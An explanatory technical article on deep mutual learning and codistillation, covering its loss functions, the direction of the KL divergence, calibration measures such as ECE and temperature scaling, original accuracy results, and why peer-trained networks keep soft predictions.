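# Deep mutual learning between neural networks and its effect on calibration

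## What is mutual learning between networks, and what is calibration?

Deep mutual learning (DML) trains several neural networks on the same task at the same time, so that each learns from both the correct answers and the other networks' predictions. The networks are called peers, and together they form a cohort. All of them start untrained, so there is no teacher in the usual sense. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) proposed the method for image recognition in *Deep Mutual Learning* and published the final version in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), a group at Google, described a close relative called codistillation in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*. In codistillation, the peers are copies of one architecture, and the main purpose is to spread a very large training run over more machines.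 Anil and colleagues acknowledged that several researchers had developed such algorithms independently.

Zhang and colleagues wanted more accurate networks, especially small ones that run fast and need little memory. Mutual learning could improve accuracy without making a network's confidence more trustworthy, because an accurate network's confidence can still differ greatly from how often it is right.

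### From logits to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input, say a photograph, to one of $K$ classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which may be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For three classes with logits (4, 2, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The other two are secondary probabilities.

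The standard measure of how wrong a prediction is during training is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 2.14 if the second is. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples. Cross-entropy against a label depends only on the probability given to the true class, so two networks that both give it 0.867 have the same loss, however they divide the remainder among the other classes.

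The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. For a target distribution $q$ and a prediction $p$ it is

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ give every class the same probability, and it becomes large when $p$ gives little probability to a class that is likely under $q$. It is not symmetric, so swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Suppose a second network is given the same photograph and produces logits (4, 0, 2). Its label loss is again 0.14, but the KL divergence between the two networks is 0.20, all of it from the two wrong classes. DML uses a KL term of this kind, called the mimicry loss, to move each network's predictions closer to those of its peers.

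The probabilities a network gives to wrong answers are worth copying because they carry information about which things resemble each other, which a bare label leaves out. This idea comes from knowledge distillation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that a trained network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. Distillation first trains a large network, or a group of them, as the teacher, then trains a smaller student to match the teacher's probabilities, usually alongside the true labels. Because the informative probabilities are often minute, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits of both networks by a number above 1, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. This makes the small probabilities large enough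 for the student to learn from them.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained on labels alone made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match a large teacher, which made 67. This is offline distillation, in which the teacher is fully trained and fixed before the student starts training. In online distillation, which includes DML and codistillation, the networks that supply the targets are still being trained.

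### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A network whose confidence runs above its accuracy is overconfident; one whose confidence runs below it is underconfident. The condition concerns groups of predictions. A single prediction is simply right or wrong, so nobody can check from one case whether 0.8 was the proper figure.

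For the same reason, any measurement has to pool predictions. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

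Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 51 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The other forty have confidence 0.65, and 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, which papers often write as 6%. Because the formula takes absolute values, you cannot tell from the ECE alone whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.

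ECE also considers only the top class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to distinguish between a person, an animal and an empty road. Two models may be equally confident that the road is empty but divide the remaining probability differently between person and animal, and ECE treats their outputs as the same. This matters for mutual learning because these secondary probabilities are much of what the peers pass to one another. Classwise ECE includes them by running the same binning separately for each class, comparing the probability given to that class with how often it is correct, and averaging over the $K$ classes.

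Classwise figures are much smaller than ordinary ECE, because most classes get a probability near zero on most inputs and contribute almost no gap. They can be meaningfully compared only on the same dataset. *Improving Accuracy and Calibration via Differentiated Deep Mutual Learning*, a later paper that proposes a variant of DML, reports an ECE of 2.26% and a classwise ECE of 0.0054 for a baseline network trained with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder and has 200 classes, the same architecture has a much higher ECE, 7.63%, but a lower classwise ECE, 0.0017.

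Good calibration does not make a model useful. Pavlovic gives the case of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its ECE is zero, and it cannot tell a cat from a toad. What it lacks is resolution, the extent to which a model's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, which catalogues 82 such measures, explains how some older scores reward both properties at once. One is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the cross-entropy again, now averaged over test examples. Another is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with the true class counted as 1 and every other class as 0:

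$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{nK} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The always-cat model does badly on them. However, both scores mix accuracy with calibration, so a fall in NLL may mean only that a network has become more accurate. NLL is also very sensitive to single cases. One test example whose label gets a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum, even though the label may be a mistake, whereas the Brier penalty for any one example has an upper limit.

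Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If 32 of the forty predictions made at 0.65 in the earlier example were right, instead of 26, the network would be underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other. With a bin for each group, the ECE would be 0.12. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.83, and the ECE would be zero because the opposite errors cancel. Very fine bins inflate ECE instead. With one prediction per bin, accuracy in each bin is 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated network has a large ECE.

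The right number of bins therefore depends on how much data there is. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found by simulation that the least biased bin count grows with the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), which studies a squared version of ECE, proves that the bias fades in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. It cites a proposal to base the number of bins on the cube root of the number of predictions, so a test set eight times larger would get twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the histogram with a fitted classifier, because histogram estimates depend on both the number and the placement of the bins. Binned ECE is still the usual measure. If two training methods differ in ECE by a few tenths of a percentage point, measured with one choice of bins on one test set, that is weak evidence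 that one is better calibrated.

### Why networks become overconfident

The cause lies partly in cross-entropy. Once a network classifies a training picture correctly, it can lower the loss further by enlarging its logits. Doubling (4, 2, 0) to (8, 4, 0) raises the top probability from 0.867 to 0.982 and cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02, although the prediction has not changed. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps favoring larger logits. A large network can get nearly every training example right, and after that the easiest way to lower the loss is to become more confident. It still makes mistakes on new pictures, and it makes them with the confidence it acquired in training.

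Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet, a type of deep image network. They trained it on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, using stochastic depth, which skips some layers at random during training. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on test images got worse, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities deteriorated. This kind of ResNet had an ECE of 12.67%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a small network of a much older design. In their experiments, greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation were all associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim causation. Memorising the training set cannot fully explain miscalibration either, because logistic regression, a far simpler model, is inherently overconfident even with plentiful data and few parameters, according to a result by Bai and colleagues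 that Lane cites.

The remedy that worked best in 2017 was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by one number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0), and the probabilities go from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. $T$ is chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out data. In the example, softening raises the log-loss by 0.26 if the first class is right and lowers it by 0.74 if the second is. Ignoring the third class, it therefore lowers the average loss on inputs like this one when the second class is right more than about 26% of the time. On the same kind of ResNet, again on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 12.67% to 0.96%. Any training method meant to improve calibration should be compared with temperature scaling, which takes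 very little computation.

Neural networks are no longer uniformly overconfident, at least on images. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, but it did not always help when the data changed. On heavily corrupted images, it left EVA, another new model, worse calibrated than no correction at all. The direction of the error matters for mutual learning because a method that softens predictions helps an overconfident network but harms an underconfident one.

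Language models add a complication because users often see a confidence the model states in words rather than a softmax probability. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, giving a rating of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions but getting only 79% of those right. Its ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.2, the best of the six.

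Temperature scaling corrects one network after training, whereas a deep ensemble combines several. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained networks independently from different random starting weights and averaged their predicted probabilities. The average benefits from disagreement among the networks, but mutual learning makes networks more alike, as Zhang and colleagues conceded.

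## How are the networks trained together?

DML adds one term to each network's loss that encourages it to agree with its peers. Apart from that term and some care to keep the networks synchronized, DML trains each network much like any other classifier.

### One training step

Take a cohort of two. Each peer starts from its own random weights, and this is essential. Two copies of one architecture with the same starting weights, the same data and simultaneous updates would make the same predictions at every step, and neither could learn anything from the other. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published then repeats these operations until both networks converge:

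1. Draw a mini-batch, which is a small random set of training examples, and give it to both peers.
2. Compute each peer's class probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, for every example.
3. Compute peer 1's loss from the labels and $p_2$, and adjust peer 1's weights to reduce it.
4. Run peer 1 again on the same examples to get its new $p_1$.
5. Compute peer 2's loss from the labels and the new $p_1$, and adjust peer 2's weights.

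Both peers need the same mini-batch because each uses the other's probabilities for a particular photograph as a target for that photograph. For one example with true class $y$, the losses are

$$L_1 = -\log p_1(y) + D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1), \qquad L_2 = -\log p_2(y) + D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

The first part of each is the ordinary label loss, and the second is the mimicry loss. Step 3 doesn't change peer 2's weights, so $p_2$ is a list of fixed numbers while peer 1 learns.

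The networks exchange only these probabilities. For a mini-batch of 64 images and 100 classes, each peer provides 6,400 numbers, whereas the smallest network in the original experiments has about half a million weights. The peers can have different architectures as long as they predict the same classes. Because the mimicry loss does not involve the label, Zhang and colleagues could also apply it to unlabelled images, using the label loss only for the labelled ones.

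### An example with three classes

Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the peers predict $p_1 = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$ and $p_2 = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$. Both have the right answer, but peer 1 is more confident. With natural logarithms, peer 1's mimicry loss is

$$D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1) = 0.70 \ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.90} + 0.20 \ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.08} + 0.10 \ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.02} = -0.176 + 0.183 + 0.161 = 0.168$$

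and peer 2's is

$$D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = 0.90 \ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.70} + 0.08 \ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.20} + 0.02 \ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.10} = 0.226 - 0.073 - 0.032 = 0.121$$

Adding the label losses of 0.105 and 0.357 gives totals of 0.274 for peer 1 and 0.477 for peer 2.

The derivative of peer 1's mimicry loss with respect to its logits is $p_1 - p_2$. *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma for any temperature, of which this is a special case. The label loss has a derivative of the same form, with the label (1, 0, 0) in place of $p_2$. For peer 1, the label contributes (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) and the mimicry loss (0.20, −0.12, −0.08), which add up to (0.10, −0.04, −0.06). Training moves the logits in the opposite direction to the derivative, so this photograph pushes the confident peer 1's logit for the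 correct class down. For the hesitant peer 2, both terms push the correct class up, and their sum, (−0.50, 0.32, 0.18), gives a stronger push than the label alone would.

Peer 1's two derivatives cancel when its prediction is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), halfway between the label and $p_2$. In effect, DML replaces the label with a softer target, the average of the label and the peer's prediction, and this target moves as the peer trains. If peer 1 reached that halfway point, and peer 2 then moved to the midpoint between the label and peer 1's new prediction, each such step would halve the remaining distance to the label. Given enough time, two peers able to fit every training example could therefore become almost certain of the labels. The mimicry loss slows the growth of confidence on training data but does not limit how high it can go. How close real peers come to certainty before training ends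 has to be measured experimentally.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Each peer's loss uses the other peer's distribution as the target, in the first position of the KL divergence. This form, often called forward KL, weights each class by the probability that the other peer gives it. In the example, peer 2 gives the third class a probability of only 0.10, but the class adds 0.161 to peer 1's loss because peer 1 gives it a probability near zero. If that probability fell further towards zero, the penalty would grow without limit.

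With the arguments swapped, so that peer 1 minimised $D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$, its own probabilities would be the weights. The derivative for class $k$ would be

$$p_{1,k}\left(\ln\frac{p_{1,k}}{p_{2,k}} - D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)\right)$$

which comes to (0.118, −0.083, −0.035) in the example. The pull on the third class is less than half what it was. It also shrinks along with peer 1's own probability: if peer 1 gave the third class 0.0001 and the second class the difference, the forward loss would still pull on the third class with a strength of about 0.1, and the reversed loss with about 0.0007. A network trained with the reversed loss would learn very little about a class it had already dismissed.

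The direction of the KL divergence also affects how confident a network becomes. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) measures this by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero for a prediction made with certainty and rises as the probabilities spread out. The paper proves that when a student is trained with forward KL to match a fixed teacher, its average entropy at an optimum equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence between them. A student that cannot quite match its teacher is therefore more uncertain than the teacher. Reverse KL usually has the opposite effect, except when the teacher is too hard to imitate. The direction can also affect accuracy. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a language model of 546 million parameters learning from one of 1.82 billion reached a cross-entropy on the data of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with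 reverse KL.

Both of these results concern a fixed teacher, and the evidence from mutual learning is less clear. Zhang and colleagues also tried a symmetric loss meant to average the two directions (the printed formula repeats one of them, presumably by mistake) and found that it made no difference. A possible reason, from Zucchet and Linderman, is that the derivatives of forward and reverse KL are nearly the same when two distributions are close. Peers trained to match each other from the start may rarely differ enough for the direction to matter, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also compared accuracy, which does not show whether the direction changes the peers' confidence.

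### More than two peers

With $K$ networks, each peer takes all the others as targets, and its loss becomes

$$L_k = -\log p_k(y) + \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{l \neq k} D_{KL}(p_l \,\|\, p_k)$$

Zhang and colleagues added the factor $1/(K-1)$ so that the true labels would continue to direct the training. Without it, each network in a cohort of five would have four mimicry terms and one label term in its loss, and the label would make up only a fifth of its combined target. With the factor, the label makes up half, whatever the size of the cohort. The other half is the average of the peers' distributions. Replacing the separate targets with that average should in theory give the same derivative, but Zhang and colleagues reported worse results when they tried it.

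Neither they nor Anil and colleagues put an adjustable weight on the mimicry loss, but later work often does. In *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020), Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues write the general form with a coefficient that can change during training. Fang and colleagues split the weight between the label and the peer, equally in their experiments. *Enhancing Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the averaged loss, applies it to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and adds a term that rewards high entropy.

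The main drawback is having to train several networks to get one. In *Knowledge Distillation by On-the-Fly Native Ensemble*, Lan, Zhu and Gong (2018) measured the computation by counting arithmetic operations. On CIFAR-100, a pair of ResNet-32s needs 2.76 × 10⁸ operations in training, compared with 1.38 × 10⁸ for one network at test time. For ResNet-110s, the figures are 10.10 × 10⁸ and 5.05 × 10⁸. The training figures are exactly double the test figures, so they leave out the second run of peer 1 in step 4. Lan and colleagues also complained that alternating updates require the programmer to carefully order the predictions and weight changes of different networks. After training, the user can discard all but one peer, which has the same size and speed as if it had trained alone.

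### Codistillation: peers on separate machines

The original form of DML requires the peers to exchange predictions at every step, which is awkward when they run on different groups of machines. Codistillation relaxes this requirement. Anil and colleagues used it to address a limit of ordinary distributed training, in which many processors hold copies of one network, compute gradients on different examples, and average them before each update. On their largest task, training a language model, adding GPUs helped up to 128, but going to 256 brought no improvement, so they used the extra 128 to train a second peer.

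Their algorithm starts with a fixed number of steps, called the burn-in, in which each network learns from labels alone. Each group of machines periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its network's current weights. After the burn-in, every group loads the latest checkpoints from the others, runs those slightly outdated networks on its own mini-batches, and averages their predictions to make a target. It then adds the cross-entropy against this target to its label loss. Cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by the entropy of the target, which the learning network cannot change, so the derivative is the same as in DML.

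The groups send weights rather than predictions, as in DML, because a group that holds a copy of its peer can compute that peer's predictions for any example, although weights are much larger to send. The groups then don't have to process the same mini-batch at the same time. They can even train on different parts of the data, whereas in DML every peer sees every example, and each peer passes on some of what it has learned from its own part.

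Using outdated checkpoints reduces communication, and Anil and colleagues expected it to do little harm. Late in training, weight changes should alter predictions on only a small part of the data. Each output also stands for the same class in every network. Hidden units, by contrast, may compute similar things in a different order in each network, which makes it pointless to average the networks' weights or gradients. In their language-model test, exchanging checkpoints every 50 steps worked well, and intervals of 100 and 250 steps slowed learning slightly.

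Fang and colleagues give some theoretical support for this tolerance. They studied networks that exchange predictions in random pairs with no central clock, and proved that if no target is more than a fixed number of versions old, the error from staleness shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The proof relies on strong assumptions about how each network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Their experiments used only up-to-date predictions, so the practical evidence on staleness comes mainly from Anil and colleagues.

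The burn-in delays the mimicry loss because an untrained peer is a poor source of targets. According to Anil and colleagues, the loss is of little use early in training and may do harm, and delaying it also lets the peers stay different for longer. Turning the loss on all at once was simpler than raising its weight gradually. On ImageNet, they turned it on after 3,000 steps. The codistilled network reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps, 28% fewer than the baseline's 7,250, although two networks were training instead of one. By step 7,250, it had reached 75.6%. Running a peer's copy could add nearly 50% to the computation in the worst case, but it added no time on the language model because the GPUs had spare capacity.

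Sodhani and colleagues later compared exchanging predictions with exchanging checkpoints. A ResNet-50 has about 800 million bits of weights, while its predictions for one image over 1,000 classes take 32,000 bits. By their formulas, with two peers and 32 images per processor, each processor transfers about a million bits per step when peers exchange predictions at every step, 16 million on average when they exchange checkpoints every 50 steps, and 1.6 billion in ordinary distributed training. In their ImageNet experiments, two peers that exchanged predictions matched the 76.1% accuracy of ordinary distributed training on the same number of GPUs while sending about a thousandth as many bits between servers.

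They achieved this only by gradually reducing to zero the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. With the usual penalty, the codistilled network underfitted the training data and lost accuracy. Mutual learning evidently acts as a regulariser itself, so a comparison that keeps other regularisers at settings chosen for a single network may understate its benefit.

### The original accuracy results

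Zhang and colleagues tested pairs drawn from three image networks: ResNet-32 (0.5 million weights), MobileNet (3.3 million) and WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet (36.5 million). The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, first when trained alone and then when trained in the pair.

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 and ResNet-32 | 68.99 → 71.19 | 68.99 → 70.75 |
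| MobileNet and ResNet-32 | 73.65 → 76.13 | 68.99 → 71.10 |
| MobileNet and MobileNet | 73.65 → 76.21 | 73.65 → 76.10 |
| WRN-28-10 and ResNet-32 | 78.69 → 78.96 | 68.99 → 70.73 |
| WRN-28-10 and MobileNet | 78.69 → 80.28 | 73.65 → 77.39 |
| WRN-28-10 and WRN-28-10 | 78.69 → 80.28 | 78.69 → 80.08 |

Every network improved, and the smaller ones generally gained more. The large network also gained from small peers. WRN-28-10 reached 80.28% accuracy when trained with a MobileNet an eleventh of its size, the same as when trained with a copy of itself. The preprint (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) misprints the first ResNet-32's gain as 1.20 points. The published version gives the correct difference between the two accuracies, 2.20 points.

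The table gives one result per network and no spread over repeated runs. On 10,000 images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of almost half a point from the choice of test images alone, so the 0.27-point gain for WRN-28-10 when trained with a ResNet-32 could easily be chance, while gains of two points or more are less likely to be. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already above 92%, the gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 points. On ImageNet, a MobileNet and a somewhat larger InceptionV1 trained together improved from 62.1% to 62.6% and from 62.7% to 63.5%, respectively. In independent experiments by Lan and colleagues, DML lowered ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 from 25.33% to 24.10%.

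The gains were larger on Market-1501, which has 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people taken by six cameras. The task is to find other pictures of the same person, and the main score, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when correct matches rank near the top. A MobileNet trained from scratch scored 50.15 alone and 54.71 in a pair. With ImageNet pretraining, the scores were 65.06 and 70.51. The preprint reported larger gains, from 46.07 to 52.15 and from 60.68 to 68.83, but part of that advantage disappeared when the networks trained alone did better.

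The order of updates also seemed to matter on Market-1501, for reasons that are unclear. When both MobileNets updated at the same time on separate GPUs instead of in turn, the score rose from 54.71 to 58.46, a further gain almost as large as that from DML itself. Zhang and colleagues concluded that peers help each other most when they are equally far along in training. But peers that update in turn are never more than one update apart, and Anil and colleagues saw little harm from predictions 50 updates old. The two studies used different tasks, so the explanation may still hold, but random variation between runs or some other difference between the two implementations could also explain the gain.

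Zhang and colleagues then trained cohorts of one to five MobileNets on the same dataset. The average individual score rose with each added network, and the peers' scores became more similar. Sodhani and colleagues found that four peers did somewhat better than two on a small translation task, but no better with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. To find out why, they gave each peer a different eighth of the features from the first block of a network already trained on CIFAR-10. When those features were kept fixed, accuracy rose steadily from two peers to eight. When all the peers instead started from random weights and received the same eighth, accuracy improved up to four peers and fell at eight. Additional peers seem to help only if they add different information.

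Zhang and colleagues reported only accuracies and ranking scores on test data in their 2018 paper, not ECE, NLL or any other measure of calibration. On Market-1501, they did not use the class probabilities at test time because they matched pictures by the networks' internal features. *Improving Accuracy and Calibration via Differentiated Deep Mutual Learning* addressed calibration in 2025.

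## What do the networks learn from one another if none is a trained teacher?

Zhang and colleagues raised the worry that untrained networks, unlike a trained teacher, would have nothing useful to teach each other. They offered two explanations for how the networks still learn. One is that each peer's predictions contain information that the labels lack. The other is that matching a peer is a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

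If DML helps because a peer's probabilities carry information about the picture, they should work better than equally soft targets that don't depend on the picture. If it helps by regularising the networks, it should help most where they overfit, and it should be able to replace some of the weight decay or other regularisers.

### What the secondary probabilities contain

The label loss soon leads all the peers to predict the same top class on the training examples, so they can learn little about it from one another. But Zhang and colleagues argued that the peers still differ in their estimates of the next most likely classes because they started from different random weights. Two peers may both classify an image as a wolf, while one gives "fox" 6% and "leopard" 1% and the other does the reverse. Training the peers to match one another's predictions pools these estimates.

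This helps only if the differences reflect something real in the pictures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, suggested why they might. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, its wheels or its windows, and most photographs of cars show more than one of these. They call such data multi-view. Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of the pictures, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. Every picture also contains one feature of the other class, a tenth as strong.

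A network trained on labels quickly learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. Those features are enough to classify 90% of the training pictures, which then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Too few examples remain for it to learn the other features, so it memorises the remaining examples by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

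One network may learn features that another misses, and faint traces of those features in a picture can affect the probabilities it gives to classes other than the correct one. Suppose a picture of class 1 contains a trace of a class 2 feature that only peer 1 can detect, and each logit is five times the strength of the features detected for that class. If peer 1's logits are (5, 0.5) and peer 2's are (5, 0), they give class 2 probabilities of 1.1% and 0.7%. Both networks classify the picture correctly, so training on the label alone does little to make peer 2 learn the missing feature, but peer 2 has to detect it to match peer 1's 1.1%.

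Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a single two-layer network can learn nearly all the features in data of this kind by matching the average of several trained networks. Matching one other trained network roughly halves the error, because the student adds the teacher's features to those it learns on its own. In their experiments with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, networks trained on labels averaged 71.66% accuracy. A network that matched one other reached 73.14%, and one that matched the average of ten reached 73.74%.

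The proofs cover fixed teachers, not peers that are still learning. Peers that start matching each other too early might settle on the same features and then have little to learn from each other. An experiment by Sodhani and colleagues with slices of a pretrained network's features is consistent with this, because accuracy kept rising as peers were added, up to eight, only when the slices were different and stayed fixed.

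### The original tests of softness and robustness

Zhang and colleagues supported the regularisation explanation with two measurements. The first was the average entropy of a ResNet-32's predictions on the CIFAR-100 training images, which was 1.71 with DML and 0.26 without it. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to predictions spread evenly over about 5.5 and 1.3 classes.

With 100 classes, the DML network's average entropy of 1.71 means that its average probability for the true class can be at most about 0.75, whereas an entropy of 0.26 allows up to 0.97. The DML network was therefore far from fully confident, even on pictures it had seen many times. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a network for giving almost no probability to a class that its peer gives some probability. Each network therefore has to give secondary classes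 more probability and spread it over more of them.

The other measurement concerned the shape of the loss around the final weights. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data. Some are sharp minima, where a small change to the weights ruins the fit, and others are flat minima, where it makes little difference. Researchers often associate flat minima with better performance on new data. Zhang and colleagues trained MobileNets on Market-1501 with and without DML, and both networks reached the same low training loss. When the researchers added random Gaussian noise to every weight, the loss of the network trained alone jumped, while that of the DML network rose much less.

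Both results fit the regularisation explanation, but they came from different networks and datasets and may not show the same thing. If the training loss on Market-1501 was close to zero, the true class had nearly all the probability, which leaves little room for the softness seen on CIFAR-100. In the noise test, noise of a given size disturbs small weights proportionally more than large ones, so a difference in the size of the weights could affect the comparison. Later work on fixed teachers gives the finding some support. *DOT* (2023), a paper about the optimisation of distillation, found that adding a distillation loss led students to flatter minima, but also to a higher loss on the task itself.

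Zhang and colleagues trained five MobileNets on Market-1501 and got worse results when each peer matched the average of the others than when it matched each of them separately. They took this as a further argument for soft targets, explaining that averaging makes the target more peaked at the true class and so removes some of the useful softness. This explanation does not work for an ordinary average of probabilities, whose entropy is never lower than the mean entropy of the predictions averaged. The two losses also have the same derivative in theory, as noted earlier.

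Averaging logits could have the effect that Zhang and colleagues described. Take the predictions (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), each with an entropy of 0.375. Averaging the probabilities gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.394. Averaging the logits gives about (0.92, 0.04, 0.04), with an entropy of 0.339, because a class keeps a high probability only if both peers assign it one. However, Zhang and colleagues' formula averages probabilities, so the cause of the worse result remains unclear, and that result is weak evidence that DML works because of softness.

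### Why matching alone cannot keep predictions soft

The penalty that Zhang and colleagues described explains why a confident network's predictions become softer when it is paired with a less confident one, but not why both networks' predictions stay soft. Their paper does not give the following argument, but it needs only their loss function, with a weight $a$ on the mimicry loss.

Take any fixed target distribution $t$ and the cross-entropy $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to $z_j$ is $-p_j$, plus 1 if $k = j$. Multiplying by $-t_k$ and adding over the classes gives $p_j - t_j$. With $y$ for the one-hot label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the logit gradients of two peers are

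$$g_1 = (p_1 - y) + a(p_1 - p_2), \qquad g_2 = (p_2 - y) + a(p_2 - p_1)$$

When these are added, the mimicry terms cancel:

$$g_1 + g_2 = p_1 + p_2 - 2y$$

In the earlier example, the two peers predict (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). With $a = 1$, their gradients add up to (−0.40, 0.28, 0.12), the same total as the label terms alone, because the mimicry terms cancel. The mimicry loss holds back the more confident peer and pushes the other forward by the same amount. The mimicry terms also cancel in a larger cohort, because the difference between each pair's predictions appears twice with opposite signs.

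Suppose training could adjust each example's logits freely. Both gradients are zero only if $p_1 = p_2 = y$, which no finite logits can produce. Training on the labels keeps raising the peers' average logit for the true class relative to the others, and the mimicry loss keeps the two sets of logits from drifting apart. Both peers' predictions therefore approach complete certainty, as the earlier example with midpoints suggested. The mimicry loss is zero whenever the predictions match, however confident they are.

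A fixed teacher $q$ has a different effect. The student's gradient, $(p - y) + a(p - q)$, is zero at

$$p = \frac{y + aq}{1 + a}$$

With $a = 1$, this is the midpoint between the label and the teacher's prediction, and longer training does not change it. Unlike a peer, a fixed teacher therefore provides a lasting soft target.

Something else must therefore keep the entropy at 1.71. Unfinished training explains at most part of it, since Zhang and colleagues report no different schedule for the network trained alone, which ended at 0.26. Training could be unfinished because the label changes the network less as its confidence grows, and because they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value every 60 epochs (passes through the training data) in a 200-epoch run.

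Real networks also cannot adjust the logits of each example freely, because the same weights produce the logits for every image. A ResNet-32 has about half a million weights for 50,000 training images, which are randomly shifted and mirrored during training. A weight change that makes the prediction for one image more certain also changes the predictions for others, and does so differently in each peer. The cancellation in the logits therefore does not carry over to the weights.

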